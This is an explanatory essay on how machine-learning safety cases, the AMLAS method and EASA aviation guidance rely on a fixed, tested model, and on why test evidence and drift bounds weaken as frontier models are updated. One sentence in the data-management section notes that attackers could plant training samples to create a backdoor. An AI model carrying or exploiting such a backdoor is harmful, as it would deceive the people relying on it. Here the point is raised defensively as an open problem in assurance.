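# The frozen-model assumption in machine-learning assurance, and what happens when frontier models keep changing

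## Safety cases, the machine-learning lifecycle and what "frozen" means

Machine-learning assurance is the work of gathering evidence that a component trained on data, rather than programmed with explicit rules, is safe enough to use. The field developed around components such as pedestrian detectors in cars and diagnostic software in hospitals. Since about 2024, AI companies and government institutes have been trying to apply its methods to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day.

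Engineers in machine-learning assurance usually test one trained model and argue from the results that it will be safe in use. This argument relies on the frozen-model assumption, which is that the model in use is the one they tested and changes only through controlled releases that they assess again. The assumption suits a braking system whose maker occasionally revises the software, but it suits frontier models less well because they seldom stay the same for long.

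### What a safety case contains

The argument usually takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Until then, energy, petrochemical and transport firms had shown that a product was safe by following design rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that a firm could follow every rule without closely examining its own risks. A safety case requires the developer to argue for an outcome, namely that the risk is acceptable, to a reader who presumes the system is unsafe until persuaded otherwise.

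*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic terms of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is anything that establishes relevant facts, such as a test report, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. The context is the setting for which the developer makes the claim, and an assumption is something taken as true in the argument without proof.

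A small example shows how the parts fit. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an emergency-braking program that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, and a second check confirms that the image resembles the training data, the car brakes. Reduced to a single claim, the case looks like this:

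| Part | In the SMIRK example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The network identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93% |
| Context | A single-lane rural road in clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian |
| Evidence | Test results on simulated scenes with a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, three figures absent from the training data |
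| Argument | The scenes vary the pedestrian's speed, direction and distance systematically, and the figures were new to the network, so the results should hold for other pedestrians in the same setting |
| Assumptions | Pedestrians are upright; the camera sits where it sat in the tests; the network in the car is the network from the tests |

The real case is much longer. It also has to address the opposite error, braking hard for a traffic cone, which the team judged very difficult for a driver to counteract. Even for this deliberately tiny setting, the method the team followed required 34 items of documentation.

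Now suppose the sun goes down. The network has not changed and the test results are still correct, but nobody tested it in the dark, so the evidence no longer supports the claim. A nearly identical example appears in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which describes the University of York method used in the SMIRK case. There, the car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when the level drops too low. Developers can often protect a claim this way, by detecting when the conditions it assumes no longer hold.

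Suppose instead that it stays light and an engineer retrains the network on more images. The road, weather and speed all match the stated context, but the 93% figure is for the old network, and a light sensor can't detect the change. The new network may well be better, but until someone tests it, the safety case relies on evidence about the old network to support a claim about the new one.

Buhl and colleagues ask that every frontier safety case include a statement of scope, listing the changes to the system that the case covers, the changes that require an updated case, and any time limit. Feakins and colleagues go further, faulting the frontier AI literature for concentrating on the moment of release, when a developer tests a finished system and reports that it found nothing wrong. They point out that engineers in established industries maintain a safety case from the first design work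 until the system leaves service.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. In a paper for the UK AI Security Institute, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI.

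### The four stages of the machine-learning lifecycle

Test results are only part of the evidence. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the development and use of a machine-learning component into four stages and lists the desiderata for each stage, which are the properties its output should have to support a safety case.

The first stage is data management. The team collects samples, creates artificial ones where real ones would be costly or dangerous to obtain, and cleans and labels them all. This produces two data sets, one for training and one for verification, which the team must keep separate. In model learning, engineers choose a type of model and a loss function, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are. They then run an algorithm that adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the loss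 is small.

Model verification comes next. The team runs the trained model on the verification data to see how well it performs on inputs it hasn't been trained on. The team can also prove some properties mathematically. If the model fails, the team returns to an earlier stage to gather more data or train the model again.

In the last stage, model deployment, engineers build the verified model into a larger system, monitor it in operation and update it. Ashmore and colleagues allow for two kinds of update. In offline maintenance, the team trains a new model away from the running system and then installs it. In online learning, the system updates itself while it operates. Only offline maintenance leaves a natural point at which to verify the new model before anyone depends on it. AMLAS focuses mainly on offline learning from labelled examples, and Hawkins and colleagues require developers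 to repeat its deployment stage for every later update.

### How developers make and serve a frontier model

A frontier language model passes through the same stages, with more steps in the middle and far more software around the result. Model learning starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous and largely unsorted collection. Buhl and colleagues, for example, sketch a safety case for an imaginary system with a trillion weights, pretrained on web text using 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) treats the state of the weights after pretraining as the baseline from which every later adaptation departs.

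Post-training is all the training after that first large run, and it shapes how the model behaves and what it can do. One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on an international scientific assessment, developers increasingly use post-training to make models more capable. A new round of post-training can therefore change the abilities that a safety case describes, even when the pretrained model is the same.

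Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Developers do it as part of post-training, and customers can do it too if the developer offers the service or publishes the weights.

A checkpoint is a set of weights that the developer saves at some point in training. AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, describes the conventional industry practice as producing a checkpoint from data in an offline process, then deploying it with no further change to the weights. A checkpoint is the nearest thing a frontier model has to SMIRK's tested network. The developer can copy it, label it and give it to an outside evaluator.

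However, hardly anyone uses a bare checkpoint. The company that runs the service normally puts a system prompt before the user's message, containing standing instructions that the user may never see. It may also connect the model to tools such as a search engine, a file store or a program that executes code. The software that ties these together is the scaffold, which gives the model its instructions, tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. For example, a model asked to repair a program can use a scaffold to have its repair executed, receive the error message and try again, perhaps dozens of times, instead of just returning text. Developers have improved such arrangements quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records substantial progress in agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and in their use of computers and tools.

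Developers of frontier models also know less beforehand about what their systems will do than SMIRK's developers did. Borg and colleagues specified what the pedestrian detector had to do and then checked whether it did. Lee and colleagues observe that developers of large language models mostly discover what a model can do after training it. Without a detailed specification, a safety case for such a model relies heavily on tests of one checkpoint with one combination of prompt, tools and scaffold.

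### Three meanings of "frozen"

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues define a frozen system precisely in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. Let *x* be the input and *z* the system's internal state, which can include its weights, its stored notes and the earlier messages in a conversation. The system samples each output from a probability distribution, *p*(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system, *z* never changes from its initial value, so the distribution depends only on *x*. For a given input, it is the same for every user on every day.

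Under this definition, a frozen system may still answer the same question differently twice, but the probability of each answer stays the same. If it refuses a certain request nine times in ten for a tester in March, it refuses that request nine times in ten for a customer in June. Testing works for such a system because the tester's sample of answers is also a sample of what the public will get for the same inputs.

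Whether a model fits the definition depends on what counts as its input. A checkpoint fits fully if *x* means all the text that reaches it, including the system prompt. But users think of the input as the question they just typed. If the application adds notes from last week's conversation without telling the user, two people can type the same question and get answers drawn from different distributions, even though the weights have not changed. Partly for this reason, people use "frozen" to describe three conditions that can hold or fail separately.

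A model can be frozen in the sense that its weights never change. A downloaded copy of published weights meets this condition until someone trains it further. Few commercial services meet it, and even the traditional industries do not require it. Lee and colleagues contrast AI with aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification, but they add that a classical safety justification is stable only until the next design change or certification cycle.

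A looser condition is that the weights change only at controlled releases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how a language model is ordinarily trained, frozen, evaluated and then deployed. The company may collect feedback while people use the model, but it trains the next version separately and evaluates that version before the switch. An evaluation then stays valid until the next update. Most assurance methods assume this looser condition, and "frozen-model assumption" refers to it here. The assumption also requires somebody to control the releases, repeat the assessment and tell those who rely on the old results. The last step often fails. Lee and colleagues note that a firm that builds its product on another company's model may find that the model has changed without notice.

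In the strictest sense, which Pacchiardi and colleagues define, a system is frozen only if its weights, system prompt, tools, scaffold and anything it has stored all stay the same. A system can fail this condition even if its weights don't change. *Context Scaling* (2026) lists ways this happens after a checkpoint has passed its safety evaluation. For example, errors in a stored summary can spread from one session to the next, and repeated updates to the stored material can shift what the system refuses to do. The paper recommends that operators keep separate version histories for memories and checkpoints so that they can undo a change to either.

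The sources disagree about whether memory counts as learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says it does not, because a model that looks up a user's name has the same weights as before. Pacchiardi and colleagues count storage that persists between sessions as a form of continual learning, meaning lasting change in a deployed system's behaviour caused by its own experience in use. The Oxford distinction is useful when something has gone wrong, since an operator can delete a bad note but has no reliable way to remove unwanted behaviour from the weights. The wider definition is better for a safety case, because the claim is about how the system behaves in use, and a stored note can change that just as new weights can.

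Four kinds of change can make the system in use differ from the one that was assessed. The developer may update the model, sometimes faster than anyone can repeat the assessment. Customers and others who hold the weights may fine-tune it outside the developer's release process. Someone may give it new tools or a better scaffold without changing the weights. The system may also learn while in use, without a new release.

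## Where the established methods rely on a fixed model

The engineers who wrote the established assurance methods expected developers to update their models. The methods still depend on a fixed model, because at each stage of the lifecycle the developer documents a particular object, such as a data set, a trained network or a set of test results. A new checkpoint can leave those documents accurate about the old model but out of date, as happened with SMIRK's retrained network.

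### What the desiderata describe

Ashmore and colleagues set out fourteen desiderata across the four stages.

| Stage | Desideratum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Relevant | The data match the intended setting; pictures of German road signs do not suit a car for British roads |
| | Complete | The samples cover the situations, and combinations of features, that the model may meet |
| | Balanced | No class or feature has too few samples compared with the others |
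| | Accurate | Measurements and labels reflect the real world |
| Model learning | Performant | The model scores well on measures that matter in the system where it will work |
| | Robust | It still performs well on inputs unlike its training data, such as a flooded road |
| | Reusable | Developers can use the model, or parts of it, in a different system |
| | Interpretable | People can analyse its outputs and the decisions that rest on them |
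| Model verification | Comprehensive | The checks cover all requirements and operating conditions, and the desiderata of the earlier stages |
| | Contextually relevant | The checks correspond to things that matter in use, such as bad weather rather than image contrast |
| | Comprehensible | People who rely on the results can understand them and trace a failure to its cause |
| Model deployment | Fit-for-purpose | The model suits this particular system; the same model may suit one system and not another |
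| | Tolerated | The rest of the system can cope with an occasional wrong output |
| | Adaptable | Developers can easily change the model after deployment |

At the data stage, the evidence describes the training set and the separate verification set. A new checkpoint hardly affects what the team knows about the verification set, because it changes neither the photographs nor the roads. If the photographs already showed British road signs, with correct labels and enough fog, they still do.

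Evidence about the training set is more fragile. If the developer adds data before retraining, nobody has yet shown that the additions are relevant, balanced or accurate. An attacker could also plant samples that create a backdoor, making the model behave as the attacker wishes on certain inputs. Ashmore and colleagues list detecting hidden backdoors as an unsolved problem. They advise developers to take existing data sets only from trustworthy sources and to protect them in transit, and each new batch would need the same care.

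Whether a dataset is complete depends partly on the model. Ashmore and colleagues want the data to cover normal operation, failures elsewhere in the system and deliberate attacks. A team can collect or simulate normal conditions, such as a fly on the camera lens, and failures, such as a cracked lens, without knowing anything about the network. But an attacker looks for small alterations to an image that make the network misclassify it, and which alterations work depends on the network. A thorough set of attack images for one checkpoint can therefore miss the weaknesses of the next.

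Evidence from the learning stage describes the model itself, so its accuracy and robustness scores apply only to the old weights. Ashmore and colleagues point out that reproducing the training of a complex model is rarely straightforward. It takes careful records of code, data and settings, which machine-learning teams often neglect. This makes it hard for a developer to keep the old scores by arguing that the new model came from the same process. Explanations of the model's behaviour are also hard to carry over. When their survey appeared in 2019, engineers could explain single decisions by a complex model but had no method that gave people a useful account of how such a model worked as a whole. An engineer who had studied fifty decisions by the old checkpoint would have to start again with the new one.

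Reusability is the only desideratum at this stage that concerns systems other than the original. Developers often start training from an existing model's weights, for instance to turn a face-recognition network into one that detects tired operators. Ashmore and colleagues compare this with reusing a software component, and suggest that some of the safety evidence might carry over, provided the assumptions behind it hold in the new setting. They also warn that faults can carry over. Both points apply to fine-tuned language models, which also start from existing weights.

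At the verification stage, the team produces a verified model and a record of results that others can use to judge whether the model suits their purpose. If the model changes, the team can reuse the requirements and test cases but needs new results. Some of the testing is also specific to one network. In the AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues describe a network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance from temperature, humidity and precipitation. It operates safely at all but three of the points the team tests, so the team may need more data around those three to find out exactly when it becomes unsafe. A retrained network may be safe at all three points but unsafe in conditions the team has barely tested.

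Mathematical proofs depend even more closely on the weights. An engineer can use a solver to prove that a network gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. The proof applies only to those particular weights, so the engineer has to run the solver again after even slight retraining. Retraining doesn't change data coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible inputs the tests include, because that is a property of the test set. But the team has to remeasure model coverage, such as the share of the network's units that the tests activate, because it depends on the network itself.

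The deployment stage starts with a verified model and its evidence. Its output, as Ashmore and colleagues put it, is "that model, suitably deployed within a system". To call the model fit for purpose, the developer needs confidence that its performance in verification represents its performance in use. The survey mentions changes of hardware as one threat to that confidence, and then lists four ways in which the inputs can come to differ from those in the tests:

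- The original data did not represent the setting well enough.
- A sensor or another part of the system fails.
- An attacker interferes.
- The world changes, perhaps because people react to the model's own behaviour.

In all four cases the model stays the same while its inputs change. The survey deals with changes to the model separately, under updating.

### How the survey treats updating

Ashmore and colleagues made "adaptable" a desideratum because they regarded change as inevitable. They thought machine-learning models might change faster than ordinary software, since a system in use can collect data for training its successor.

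They suggest three ways to update a system safely. A developer can first put the system in a safe state. For example, an autonomous car might be parked with the brake on, the doors locked and nobody inside, perhaps only on the owner's driveway. If the system cannot stop, it can run two identical channels, so that engineers can update the backup while the live one works and then swap them. The third option is to use a programming language that lets engineers replace code while it runs. In each case the developer also has to guard against corrupted or half-loaded files, check compatibility and prevent the loading function from starting by accident. The aerospace industry takes similar precautions when it loads software onto aircraft in the field. A manufacturer with many vehicles may want to release the new model gradually and measure its effects. How to monitor and control the mixture of versions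 across a fleet was still an open problem.

These precautions get a new model into place without mishap. They provide little evidence that the new model is safe, apart from what a gradual release reveals once some customers already have it. In their survey, Ashmore and colleagues list twelve deployment methods, of which only two support updating. Those two, managing the update process and controlling diversity across the fleet, both concern the rollout. They conclude that methods for updating models are scarce and typically cannot provide the assurance that a safety-critical system needs.

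Ashmore and colleagues suggest that one reason for the gap is that few if any manufacturers had large numbers of autonomous systems in use in 2019. They add that engineers could borrow methods for integration and monitoring from older practice, but that updating a model with data from its own operation has no clear counterpart in software engineering.

Online learning receives even less attention. Ashmore and colleagues leave it to the learning stage, where their main concern is whether the system has enough computing power. They offer no method for showing that a model is still safe after it has changed itself.

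### AMLAS and the place of the model in the argument

The York researchers used the survey as a starting point for AMLAS, their method for turning evidence from the lifecycle into a safety case. They published it as guidance in 2021 and as a journal article in 2025. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. At each stage the developer fills in an argument pattern, a template with blanks for the details of the particular system.

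*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with an imaginary self-driving car that must recognise stop signs. In the scoping stage, safety engineers work out what the car needs from its detector. When a stop sign is within 80 metres, the detector must find it in 95% of video frames. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

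The next stage turns these needs into a requirement that machine-learning engineers can test. The detector must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed outlines. It must do so across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, sign damage and objects in front of the sign.

The team then assembles the data. Its images come from Germany, so the team has to remove the signs that do not appear on British roads. Too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds artificial images of it.

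In the learning stage, the team trains many candidate models. Paterson and colleagues note that each candidate is different because training involves chance. If several meet the requirements, the team picks the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms. An engineer who repeats the training with the same data and settings may therefore get a model with a different balance.

Verification uses data the developers have never seen, with extra images of conditions known to be hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The team increases the fog until the score drops below 0.90, then checks whether the car is likely to encounter fog that thick.

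The blanks around the claim that the model meets its safety requirements include one each for the fixed model, the requirements and the data. When the developer puts a new checkpoint into the model's blank, they can follow the argument down to find what needs replacing, beginning with the test results and the log of training decisions, but the description of the road doesn't change. A safety case in this form makes it harder to overlook which evidence is out of date, though it doesn't make the old evidence apply to the new model.

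The two versions of AMLAS call for different records in the deployment stage. Hawkins and colleagues ask for an erroneous behaviour log, in which the team predicts the wrong outputs the model may give so that engineers can design a suitable response to each. Paterson and colleagues replace it with a deployment assumptions log, which records what the developers assumed about the hardware, sensors, software libraries and likely inputs, and how the system will detect that it has left its safe scope. The safety case must then include an argument that somebody will deal acceptably with any assumption that fails during operation.

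A safety claim about a changing model needs a list of validity conditions, the facts that must hold for the claim to stand. The assumptions log is an early form of such a list, but its examples all concern the model's surroundings. For a frontier system, the developer would have to add the checkpoint, system prompt, tools and scaffold, since any of them can change while the hardware stays the same.

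### Updates and scope in AMLAS

Developers must repeat the deployment stage for every update, and that stage takes a verified model as its input. They must therefore verify a retrained model again before deploying it.

Paterson and colleagues give an example of a small change that requires new tests. The team developed the stop-sign detector with one software library, but the small computer in the car needs a lighter one, so the team has to compress the network by storing its weights with less precision. The network hasn't been retrained and its purpose is the same, but the loss of precision may make it less accurate. The team therefore reruns the verification on the car's own hardware to show that the network still meets the three original requirements. Another round of post-training is a larger change than rounding the weights, so it certainly requires new tests too.

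Hawkins and colleagues also describe ways to test a model under real conditions before anyone depends on it. In a shadow deployment, the new system runs in its real environment while an established system stays in control. They also imagine a hospital that runs a six-month trial of a program for diagnosing retinal disease, during which clinicians make every decision and can overrule the program. A developer can use either approach for an original or updated model, but a six-month trial is only worth running if the model will stay in service for a long time afterwards.

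The York researchers designed their method mainly for offline supervised learning, or training on labelled examples. In a footnote to the 2025 article, Paterson and colleagues say they are primarily concerned with traditional components, such as image classifiers, rather than generative models, such as large language models. Another team applied the method to the AI Clinician, a program that learned by reinforcement learning to recommend doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. That team found it hardest to define the scope and the safety requirements, because the hospital setting and the disease are so uncertain. Yet it had only one condition and two kinds of treatment to consider, far fewer possibilities than the developer of a general-purpose assistant faces.

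Paterson and colleagues also leave open how to build monitoring that keeps the requirements and verification evidence valid throughout a system's life. They plan to extend AMLAS to provide continuous assurance. So the gap identified in the 2019 survey was still open six years later, even for the narrow components AMLAS was designed for.

### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators state the fixed-model condition explicitly. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Companies can use it to see, before formal rules arrive, what the agency is likely to expect. A level 1 system assists a person, who makes the decisions and carries them out. A level 2 system can select and carry out actions itself, while a person keeps full oversight and can override it.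 AIN's *EASA provides more guidance AI aviation* (2024), a trade-press report, emphasises that the agency wants humans to stay involved.

The paper's central idea is learning assurance. Aviation engineers normally gain confidence in software by tracing each part of it to a written requirement, but they cannot do this for trained weights. EASA therefore asks developers to show, through planned and systematic work, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements and perform well enough on new inputs.

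EASA draws the process as a W. After setting the requirements, the team manages the data, trains the model and verifies the learning process. It then implements the model on the equipment that will run it and verifies the model again there, for much the same reason that the York team retests its compressed detector.

EASA limits the guidance to "offline learning processes where the model is 'frozen' at the time of approval" and explicitly excludes online learning. Aviation engineers grade equipment by how serious its failure would be. For aircraft equipment, EASA will at first accept frozen models trained by supervised learning only below the two highest grades. The limit is even lower for unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels.

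A model frozen at approval can still be followed by later versions, but each one must be handled as a change to an approved product. EASA expects organisations to consider how machine learning affects their existing procedures, including those for managing change. In air traffic management, for example, current European rules require a provider to put any change to its hardware, software, procedures or personnel through a change-management process and obtain the authority's approval for the complete change. A company that provides air traffic services must also carry out a safety assessment. A retrained model would presumably go through the same process as any other new software. This process suits a few releases with long gaps between them, but it has no obvious way to handle a model that changes between one flight and the next.

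In November 2025 EASA began to turn the guidance into rules by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers levels 1 and 2, and both supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to the separate branches of aviation.

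In 2026, EASA announced a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by August 12. EASA (2026) listed three additions: reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, and level 3 systems, which may operate with the human user at a distance or absent. It did not list online learning. Adding reinforcement learning doesn't by itself remove the requirement for a fixed model, since engineers can do all the training in a simulator and fix the weights before they apply for approval.

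In a 2026 discussion paper for aviation regulators, EASA describes AI assurance as including performance monitoring and configuration control. Configuration control means keeping an exact record of which version of each part is in use. An authority that approves a frozen model needs that record to tell whether the aircraft still carries that model.

### Which parts do not depend on a fixed model

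The work done before training is the most durable part of these methods. Hawkins and colleagues want the first safety requirements to hold whatever technology engineers later choose. The 80 metres in the stop-sign example comes from the car's speed and braking distance, so the figure also applies to later detectors. Requirements written as machine-learning scores are a little less durable. A minimum mean average precision makes sense only for a detector that draws outlines around objects, and engineers who switched to another kind of model would have to translate the original requirement again.

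Verification data and test procedures can also be reused when a new checkpoint replaces an old one, although the data can become less useful with repeated use. Hawkins and colleagues withhold these data from the developers, who might otherwise fix failures on particular samples instead of the general weakness. If a team verifies ten successive versions on the same images and reports each failure in detail, the developers gradually learn what is in the set. A developer who updates often therefore needs fresh verification data regularly, as well as a good original set.

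Safeguards around the model can keep working when the weights change, and the "tolerated" desideratum requires such safeguards. Ashmore and colleagues describe a simple monitor that checks whether the model's output is reasonable. If it isn't, a switch hands over to a component that engineers built and verified by traditional methods, or substitutes a fixed safe value. Neither the monitor nor the fallback needs any information about the network. The survey lists as an open problem how to define a monitor that is strict enough to protect people but loose enough to leave the model useful. The problem is harder for a language model, because a reasonable range is much easier to write down for a steering angle than for an essay or a computer program.

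Other safeguards depend on how the old model behaved. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that should be right 80% of the time but does not achieve this on every frame. The system compensates by taking the majority result from several consecutive frames. This works well if the errors are scattered, but a new network with the same overall accuracy could make its errors in long runs, and then the majority would be wrong too. Monitors that compare incoming data with the training data have a similar weakness, because a new training set changes what counts as unusual. After an update, the developer therefore has to check the safeguards as well as the model.

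Developers may even need to revisit the hazard analysis, which lists the ways the system could cause harm. Paterson and colleagues mention a team that had applied AMLAS to a decision-support program for diagnosing prostate cancer. During deployment, the team found a hazard it had missed at the design stage. The program could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map, so the team went back to the beginning of the safety analysis.

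That program had one narrow task. A retrained stop-sign detector may perform worse than the old one, but it will still only report signs, so the old list of hazards is still a good starting point. A new checkpoint of a frontier model may be able to do something that nobody considered when they wrote the list, in which case both the list and the requirements derived from it are incomplete.

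## Why test results do not carry over to a changed model

Even if an update introduces no new hazards, tests of the old model can't establish how often the new model will fail in familiar ways. A run of successful tests supports a claim about later use only if the probability of failure stays the same, and an update can change it.

### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose that a model fails on a randomly chosen request with probability *p*, and that each test is independent of the others. The probability of *n* passes in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper limit on the failure rate, the tester looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

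(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left-hand side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so *np* is about ln 20, or 3.0, and the limit is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is about 0.1%.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, apply this rule to software that performs safety functions, such as shutting down a reactor. Raising the confidence to 99% takes 4,600 clean tests instead of 3,000, and a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. They also set out the conditions for using the rule:

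- The probability of failure is constant, which requires the same program throughout.
- The inputs in use follow the same distribution as the inputs in the tests.
- The trials are independent, so nothing left in memory from one trial affects the next.
- The testers notice every failure. If they miss half, 3,000 apparently clean tests support a limit of only 0.2%.

Ladkin and Littlewood assume that a program always gives the same output for the same input. A frozen language model doesn't always do this, but the rule requires only a fixed probability of failure, which a frozen model has. The tester can treat a whole conversation as one trial, provided that the model carries nothing over to the next conversation.

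The condition on inputs is stricter than it looks. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software that stops doing its safety job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The maker's operating records contain no examples of that combination, because nobody counts maintenance as normal use. A customer's inputs could match those records in every other respect, and the software would still fail whenever the combination turned up.

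An update violates the condition that the program stays the same. It may also change the inputs, for instance if people give a more capable model harder tasks. Tests can still be independent and carefully graded, but this only helps if the developer runs new ones. If the developer ran 3,000 tests on the old model and has run ten on the new one, only those ten count as tests of the new model.

### How confidence falls over a series of updates

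A developer might reply that updates seldom make a model worse. We can work out how much this helps if we treat the 95% as a degree of belief. Although a confidence limit actually describes how often a method gives a correct answer over many uses, an assessor who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would also be 95% sure, after 3,000 tests without a failure, that the rate was at most 0.1%.

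Suppose each update has a probability *q* of making the model worse. After *k* updates, the 0.1% claim can be false only if it was false at the start or at least one update made the model worse. By the union bound, the probability that any of these things happened is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, 0.05 + *kq*. The assessor's confidence in the claim is therefore at least 0.95 − *kq*.

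| Chance that an update does harm | After 1 update | After 4 | After 12 | After 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.946 | 0.934 | 0.902 | 0.742 |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.35 | no guarantee |

With monthly updates and a 1% chance (*q*) that each one causes harm, confidence falls to 0.83 within a year. To keep it at 0.90, *q* must be about 0.4% or less. These figures use the union bound, which holds even if harmful updates tend to cluster. Assuming independence would raise the 0.83 only to 0.84.

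The bound is pessimistic in one respect, since it treats any worsening as enough to break the claim. If the original failure rate was far below 0.1%, the model could get slightly worse and still meet the limit. However, the developer can't determine from 3,000 tests without a failure how far below the limit the original rate was.

A small *q* is also hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* previous projects. An assessor who has no prior knowledge should put the probability of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the same formula applies to updates, a developer needs 98 harmless updates in a row to justify a *q* of 1%, and about 240 to keep confidence at 0.90 for a year of monthly updates. The developer would also have to know that each of those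 updates was harmless and that the next update will resemble them.

In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest a much more cautious figure for bug fixes. Programmers succeed more often than they make things worse, so an assessor can safely assume an even chance that a fix succeeds. On that assumption, a single update cuts the guaranteed confidence from 0.95 to 0.45.

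The calculation also leaves out how much worse the model might become. Littlewood and Strigini call the possible harm from a bad fix "unbounded", because a repair can introduce a new fault of any size. In their view, the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be running the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

### Limiting how far the model can drift

The developer could instead try to show that the update changed the model too little to matter. Some proposals would have regulators require a drift bound, which is a limit on the difference between the old and new models' outputs.

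One measure of that difference is total variation. For a given input, it is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to the same event. It is 0 if the models behave identically and 1 if they never give the same answer. A failure is one such event, so its probability can't rise by more than the total variation. If the total variation is at most δ when averaged over the inputs met in use, then

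new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + δ

If each update can change the probability of any set of answers by at most δ, that limit is attractive because it covers every kind of bad answer, including kinds nobody has thought to test for. With δ = 0.001, one update can raise a failure rate of 0.1% to at most 0.2%. These increases can add up, so twelve such updates could raise the rate to 1.3%.

Developers more often measure Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, they take answers from the old model and average the logarithm of the old model's probability for each answer divided by the new model's. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

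total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

Even a KL divergence of 0.02 nats gives δ = 0.1, which would let a failure rate of 0.1% rise to 10.1%. To guarantee δ = 0.001 this way, the developer must keep the divergence to about 0.000002 nats.

Pinsker's inequality gives a loose bound when failures are rare. The proof in *ThinkSafe* (2026) includes a tighter bound, which compares the two models' probabilities for a single event. If that event is a failure, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats can raise its rate from 0.1% to about 2.4%, and guaranteeing a rate below 0.2% requires a divergence below about 0.0003 nats. This limit allows more change than Pinsker's inequality does, but real changes to models are still far larger.

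For example, Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured the divergence that results when engineers compress a language model's weights, as the York team did with its stop-sign detector. At four bits per weight, the median divergence was 0.108 nats per token, the fragment of text a model produces in one step. The divergence of a complete answer is the sum over its tokens, so a 500-token answer could stay within 0.0003 nats only if its tokens averaged 0.0000006 nats each.

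Fine-tuning can change a model even more. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), models given ordinary supervised fine-tuning differed from their base model by an average of 2.44 nats on the first token. At that distance, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in probability only to a value above 1, which rules out nothing. None of the fine-tuned models answered more than 9 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, while the base model answered 15.

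A developer can avoid the looseness of Pinsker's inequality by measuring total variation directly, though this doesn't reduce the change in the model's outputs. Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models and found that the share of tokens on which the model's top prediction changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05.

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, show how widely the effects of a narrow update can spread. They trained a model on medical questions, then tested it on multiple-choice questions from other fields. Its accuracy there rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 9.9% of its answers changed, and 7.7% switched between right and wrong. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy might have seen just the improvement.

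The researchers could reduce an update's side effects by training the new model to keep the old model's decisions on unrelated material. They then needed a few hundred to a few thousand questions to certify that at most 5% of the unrelated decisions had changed. This is useful to a developer who wants to limit an update's effects, but 5% is fifty times the failure rate in the example. In open-ended chat, they could not certify any update. Even without an update, processing requests in different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of the model's responses.

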